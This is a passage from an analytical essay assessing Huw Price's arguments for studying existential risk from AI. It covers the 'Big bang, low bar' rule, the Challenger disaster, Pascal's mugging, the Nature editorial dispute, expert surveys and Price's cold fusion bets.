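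Brooks thought that natural disasters were much scarier. But Brooks's own figures put the chance of a catastrophic supervolcano at about one in 1,000 per century (one is expected within the next 100,000 years) and the chance of an asteroid impact of global significance at about one in 5,000 per century (about two are expected every million years). Price gave roughly the same reasons for leaving natural disasters out. Brooks's figures are based on a record of past events, while Price's ten percent is based on conversations with people who knew more than he did, so comparing them cannot show that AI is the larger danger.

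Price's requests were usually modest. In his evidence to Parliament, he said it did not "seem alarmist" to describe AGI as perhaps only decades away, citing a survey in which most AI researchers thought it would more likely than not arrive well within the century. He recommended a standing body under the government's chief scientific adviser to monitor the long-term future of AI. Looking back in 2024, he wrote that he was much more confident that the subject needed study than about what the study would find.

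People who worked on AI could still find all this overdone. Dechter (2013) replied to the essay in *Is AI scary?* three days after it appeared and was "not remotely worried". Dechter felt that many months of work on a somewhat evolutionary AI algorithm had made this pessimism about AI's progress an informed one, but chose not to explain the pessimism, so the reply is testimony more than argument. Price could not easily dismiss it, though. He had first taken the danger seriously partly because Tallinn had his feet "so firmly on the ground in the software business", and if Tallinn's experience counts as evidence, Dechter's should too.

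### Whether machines could be so capable

Brooks's other objection was that engineers had been trying to build self-aware machines for decades without success. Price knew that people would say this, and most of the *New York Times* essay is an attempt to answer it. The argument rests on three propositions:

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are highly contingent, the product of biological constraints and accidents.
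2. Even so, this intelligence is essential to us. It is more or less who we are, and it accounts for our success as a species.
3. Technology is likely to give us the means to bypass the biological constraints, by altering our own minds or by building machines with comparable capabilities.

Price illustrated the first two by comparing human intelligence to a volcano like Mount Fuji. People have lived on this peak for hundreds of generations, and its height lets them dominate the country around it. Evolution limited that height because the brain had to fit through a birth canal, run on limited energy and develop from earlier brains. Engineers do not work under those limits. If they can reshape the mountain or build higher ones, the most important fixed point in human life will start to move.

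The first two propositions are fairly safe. The argument depends mainly on the third, which Price acknowledged was the most contested. To critics who said that nobody knows what intelligence is, he gave what he called a pragmatist's answer: "Don't think about what intelligence is, think about what it does." Roughly, it lets humans control their environment better than any other species can. One can then ask, without using the word "intelligence", whether machines might do this better still.

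Price's pragmatist answer disposes of the worry about self-awareness in both Brooks and Dyer, because a machine could control things without being conscious of them. Price applied it to other supposed differences between minds and computers as well. Perhaps no computer will ever write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, but he saw no reason to think that a machine needs those abilities to control the planet. He passed too quickly, however, over possible objections to the word "control". He said that machines already control things "in some sense", since they drive cars. Driving a car is very different from running Earth's environment, and his answer clarifies the question without showing that machines could progress from one to the other.

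Price gave a two-part answer to sceptics who doubted that AI could match human intelligence. The first part, the "blow to the head", is that we can study how biology produces intelligence, since most of the work is done by "the glop inside our skulls". Anyone who understands how the brain does this will understand, at least in principle, how to do it artificially. In the second part, the "blow from below", Price asked sceptics how far they thought AI could get. Could a machine do what a fish does, or an early mammal? Wherever they drew the line, they had to say what biology did next that no machine could possibly do, and Price had no idea what a plausible answer would be.

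Both parts of Price's argument work against someone who says that machines can *never* match people, but they are much weaker against someone who says that it will take a very long time. Price conceded that biology might already have reached some fundamental maximum, or that working out how the brain does it might be beyond us for the foreseeable future. He responded only by asking again about betting the grandchildren. In this passage, which Dechter chose to quote, Price shifts from how likely machines are to match people to how bad it would be if they did. The blow from below has a similar weakness, because a slope with no impassable point could still take centuries to climb.

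Price told the Associated Press that it was "a reasonable prediction" that intelligence would escape the constraints of biology in this century or the next. His essay ends more cautiously. In it, he sees no good reason to believe that this will never happen, or that it won't happen on a time scale people could reasonably care about. That argument is enough to make the possibility worth thinking about, but it doesn't support a prediction, which needs reasons in favour.

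In August, Price and Tallinn had written that computing power was doubling every two years, that machines had already surpassed people at chess and trivia games, and that a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom for copying the human brain in software pointed to the middle of the century. They said that the steeply rising curve of computing power and the horizontal line of human ability "seem destined to intersect", but it was not clear that the two belonged on the same graph. The founders admitted that nobody knew the size of the gap. In a radio discussion with Grossman that week, almost everyone agreed that there was not enough evidence to predict a date.

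Price's prediction is easier to defend because "this or the next century" gave him nearly two hundred years, and betting against an entire field of engineering for that long would have been rash. Some informed people still did. Price said in the Templeton interview that Margaret Boden, a pioneer of cognitive science and a great supporter of the centre, thought AGI unlikely in this century or the next. "Reasonable" seems about right for the prediction if it means that a sensible person could hold the view, rather than that the evidence of 2012 required it.

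Price and Tallinn had also named a more specific threshold, the point at which computers become better programmers than humans. They thought technology would then advance at the speed of computers rather than of human thought. In 2026 AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People can still argue about whether that makes them better programmers overall, but the threshold is no longer remote, only fourteen years into a window of nearly two hundred years.

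## Price's case for studying disasters that seem unlikely

Price could not show when, or whether, machines would match people, but one of his arguments didn't depend on this. He argued that a possible disaster deserves study if it is bad enough, even if it will probably never happen. He and Tallinn made this point informally in 2012, and by 2024 Price had turned it into a rule with a slogan.

### The suspicious package and the seat belt

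In their August 2012 article in The Conversation, Price and Tallinn pointed out that people send expensive robots to inspect suspicious packages, although only a tiny proportion turn out to be bombs. They thought it would also be sensible to be suspicious of AI "even if we had good reason to think the risks are very small". But they did not think anyone had such a reason, because nobody knew enough to estimate the risks with much confidence. They added that feeling optimistic is not the same as having good reason to be optimistic.

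Price and Tallinn had not said that the risk from AI was small. A reader could easily think the founders believed it was, because Rees was using the phrase "low-probability high-consequence" at about the same time.

The comparison makes the case look a little easier than it is. Bomb squads have dealt with many packages and know roughly how few explode, but nobody had any record of highly intelligent machines. Price and Tallinn saw a more hopeful difference in that developers were still assembling AI piece by piece, so there might be time to make it safer.

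Price ended his January 2013 *New York Times* essay with Tallinn's comparison to a seat belt, which makes sense to wear even if an accident is unlikely and the belt might not help. Price fairly conceded that seat belts occasionally make things worse. But seat belts cost almost nothing and already exist, whereas in 2013 nobody knew what the equivalent for AI would be. The comparison is therefore a better argument for looking for precautions than for adopting any particular one.

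### "Big bang, low bar"

Price (2024) makes the argument most fully in *Big bang, low bar*, a short paper in *Royal Society Open Science*. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan for this rule that would be as well known in science as "correlation is not causation", so that nobody would have an excuse for forgetting it.

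Price took this reasoning from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that people deciding under uncertainty are responsible for considering the consequences of being wrong. An emergency department tests many patients whose hearts turn out to be healthy, because sending home someone with a heart attack would be much worse than testing a healthy person. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Douglas sees no reason to exempt scientists from this responsibility.

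Price concluded that anyone who wants to dismiss an existential risk should bear a heavier burden of proof than someone who wants it examined, because overlooking a real danger is the worse mistake. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the heavier burden for a similar reason: a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. Price applied this reasoning even to experts in AI, asking whether those who dismiss the risk had realistically estimated the chance that they were wrong.

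His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had damaged the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had warned six months earlier of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but after a NASA official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, they overruled their engineers.

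NASA's managers told the commission investigating the Challenger accident that they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher. The shuttle flew 135 times and two crews died, so the engineers' estimate was far closer to the actual rate.

*Challenger* is a good example of how institutions can mishandle a warning, but Price chose a warning that came true. He did not ask how often engineers object to a launch that then goes well, and without that number we can't tell from this case how much weight a warning deserves. He did acknowledge that Boisjoly's team had designed the part that failed, while AGI was "not launching tomorrow" and nobody could inspect it.

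### How low the bar is

Price turned to commercial aviation for a safer standard than the shuttle's. He assumed about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year. That makes one serious accident per 12 million flights, which he rounded to 1 in 10 million. He called this "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable level of risk for an AI that could threaten the species.

Price compared seven lives with eight billion but did not calculate the expected losses. The table illustrates the calculation, which multiplies the chance of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. The expected loss is the average number of deaths per attempt if people could repeat the same gamble many times.

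| Case | Chance of disaster | Lives at stake | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle launch, managers' figure | 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 0.00007 |
| Shuttle launch, engineers' figure | 1 in 100 | 7 | 0.07 |
| Human extinction at the aviation benchmark | 1 in 10 million | 8 billion | 800 |
| Human extinction at the engineers' figure | 1 in 100 | 8 billion | 80 million |

Even at the aviation benchmark, the expected loss from extinction is about 11,000 times that of a shuttle launch at the engineers' estimate of the risk. The two would be equal if the chance of extinction were about 1 in 114 billion. This calculation leaves out future generations, which would make extinction look even worse, and any lives that AI might save.

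The airline benchmark is a risk per flight, but Price did not say whether the AI figure applies to each new system, each year or the whole future of the technology. If companies release hundreds of systems a year, a risk of 1 in 10 million per system adds up to much more than 1 in 10 million per year.

### The dispute with Nature

Price wrote the paper because of a June 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial said that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for AI, which helps technology companies attract investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also said that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. It ended by contrasting "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of "actual risks".

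Price and Matthew Connelly, then CSER's director, published the first reply within a month, in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They called the dismissal "inappropriate and irresponsible" and urged Nature to reconsider. In the 2024 paper, which he wrote alone, Price called the dismissal "little short of reckless". He argued that the editors could not possibly have had the expertise to rule the danger out, and that they had questioned the motives of leading scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. He also asked why people could not worry about both kinds of risk.

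Price was right about the phrase "actual risks", which implies that the other risks are not real. Nature had offered no evidence for that. But the editorial's two objections concern the effects of doomsday talk, not the probability of doomsday, so someone could accept Price's rule and still think the talk does harm. The rule even gives Nature some support. The journal warned that an arms race in military AI was raising the risk of "catastrophic conflict". If doomsday talk might feed that race, a possibility Price did not discuss, then under his rule the potential harm is large enough to take seriously even if it seems unlikely.

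In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined Nature's causal claims. They broke the argument into its supposed effects and asked whether each one exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it distracts anyone. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than fear. California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which does not fit the argument. They found the argument largely unsupported, though they accepted that there could be some trade-offs. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so the team had some stake in the question.

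### Pascal's mugging

The best-known objection to rules like Price's is Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if you decide by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, he can always name a reward big enough to outweigh your doubt. The same reasoning applies to threats, so anybody could stop any project by claiming that it might destroy the world.

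Price called this "a reasonable point". He answered that people have to rely on experts to decide which warnings to take seriously, and that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because "claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny". To support the claim about probabilities, he cited only a 2021 survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where worry about existential risk is common.

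Broader surveys mostly support him. In one survey, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent, which is 500,000 times the aviation benchmark. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40 percent of the thousands of researchers in the largest such survey saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes.

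Field also surveyed 111 AI experts. About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate these risks. Since the two figures add up to 120 percent, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements, which is a consistent position and close to the one Price recommends to sceptics. The sample is weak, however, because only about 10 percent of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers who replied came from a fellowship programme on AI safety.

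Typical expert estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny, although some experts, such as the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, put it at effectively zero. These estimates are opinions about something that has never happened. Price answered that risk managers often have only rough expert judgements to work with, and that doing nothing is also a choice. This is true, but the victim in Pascal's mugging could use the same argument to defend handing over his money.

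His second answer also makes much of his own rule unnecessary. If the risk is around 5 percent, ordinary caution is enough to justify studying it, without a threshold of 1 in 10 million. Such a low threshold matters only against people like LeCun, who would have to be more than 99.9999 percent sure that the disaster won't happen to dismiss the risk under his rule. Hardly anyone can be that sure about a new technology, so the rule would also justify studying a great many imaginary disasters, and it provides no way to choose which to study first.

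### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Agar and Vilaça (2025) focus on that question of priorities in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*. They accept that a hostile superintelligence is possible, but say the same of an alien battle fleet arriving in 2030. They call Skynet "charismatic", like a Siberian tiger, and compare climate change to the sandy blind mole-rat, an endangered animal that few people care about. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry" to argue that too much fear of Skynet leaves too little for climate change.

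This is almost the opposite of Sandberg's complaint that the Terminator makes people dismiss AI risk, though both could be right about different people. Agar and Vilaça usefully separate worry that comes from new evidence from worry that comes from a film, but they say they don't estimate the AI risk. Without an estimate, they can't show that people worry about it too much.

Their idea of a finite pool implies that reading about AI as a threat to humanity should reduce concern about its present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines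 made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment, so it was quite possibly due to chance.

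The experiments are evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that one worry displaces another in a reader's mind, but they can't show what happens to money or political attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes the same reservation about funding and regulation. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, complains that scholars of existential risk would rather contemplate AI than study calamities for which there is plenty of data. Price's reason for leaving out natural disasters partly answers this complaint.

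Hoes and Gilardi also found, awkwardly for Price, that participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about as high as that of present harms like misinformation and job losses. A ten-point scale leaves little room to show that extinction is worse, but the result suggests that many people don't compare disasters by size at all. A slogan may not change this. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

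### Cold fusion

Price had already applied the rule to cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear fusion in a simple device at room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and most physicists came to regard cold fusion as pseudoscience. Price argued that missing something good can be as disastrous as meeting something bad, as when hungry sailors sail past an island. The world badly needs clean energy, and checking a false lead wastes only some time and money. He proposed that cold fusion deserved serious attention if it had even a 5 percent chance of being real.

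His critics accepted the principle but thought the probability was far below 5 percent. Several of them bet against him at long odds. Price would win if, after three years, the inventor Andrea Rossi or his rival Robert Godes had produced evidence making it more than 50 percent likely that his device generated substantial excess heat. In March 2019 Price gave up on Rossi, citing evidence of dishonesty, but thought it "greatly more likely than not" that Godes's company had what it claimed. A few months later three judges, all physicists, decided that neither inventor had met the standard. The winnings went to research on existential risk.

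Price did not think losing the bets refuted him, because they used a 50 percent bar and his argument used a 5 percent one. He reported that the judges were more open than some of his opponents to the idea that the field met the lower bar. He was also encouraged that Google had been funding cold fusion experiments since 2014, for much the same reason he had given. The Google team found no evidence of cold fusion, which reassured his opponents, but Price thought it mattered more that Google had considered the search worthwhile.

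Price was right that the bets did not settle the main question, but they do count against his judgement of probabilities, which the rule depends on. He had looked into the field because it might have a small chance of being real, and came to think that one company had probably succeeded. By 2022 he put the chance that a Japanese company's claims were true at 80 percent or more, despite Google's failure. He also noted that one of 18 reviewers for the US Department of Energy in 2004, more than 5 percent, had found the evidence completely convincing, but the share of reviewers who believe a claim isn't the probability that it is true.

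Some of the critics had links to Silicon Valley's rationalist community, many of whose members take AI risk very seriously. They and Price could agree on the rule and still disagree about cold fusion, because the rule sets a minimum probability for studying a danger or an opportunity but gives no way to estimate that probability. It also doesn't specify when to stop looking. A failed search ought to lower the probability, and after enough failures it should fall below even a 5 percent threshold, which would exclude the subject.

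### A bar for study and a bar for action

Price's argument about cold fusion works only if false positives do little harm. This is usually true of research, but not of halting a technology. Suppose, as an illustration, that a research programme uses money that could have saved one life, and removes a thousandth of the risk of extinction. If the risk is above 1 in 8 million, the programme saves more lives on average than the money would have saved otherwise. Now suppose that a long pause in AI development causes a million deaths by delaying new medicines. To justify the pause, the risk would have to be above 1 in 8,000 even if the pause removed all of it, and above 1 in 80 if the pause removed only a hundredth.

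In "Big bang, low bar", Price moved from the level of risk that would be acceptable to the bar for taking a risk seriously without clearly distinguishing the two. But a developer who had to prove a risk below 1 in 10 million before releasing a system might never release one, and then the NASA official's question about waiting until April would be fair. Price's recommendation was much milder. He wanted researchers on short-term and long-term risks to work together, which would take few resources and needs no estimate as precise as the aviation figure.

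Experts in 2026 still disagreed about which dangers should come first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick, from a list of 24 AI risks, the three that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 percent. "Dangerous capabilities", the closest of the five leading answers to what Price had in mind, received 21.6 percent. An even spread would have given each risk 12.5 percent. Many of these experts therefore took dangerously capable AI seriously even over five years, a much shorter period than the century or two that Price had allowed in 2012.
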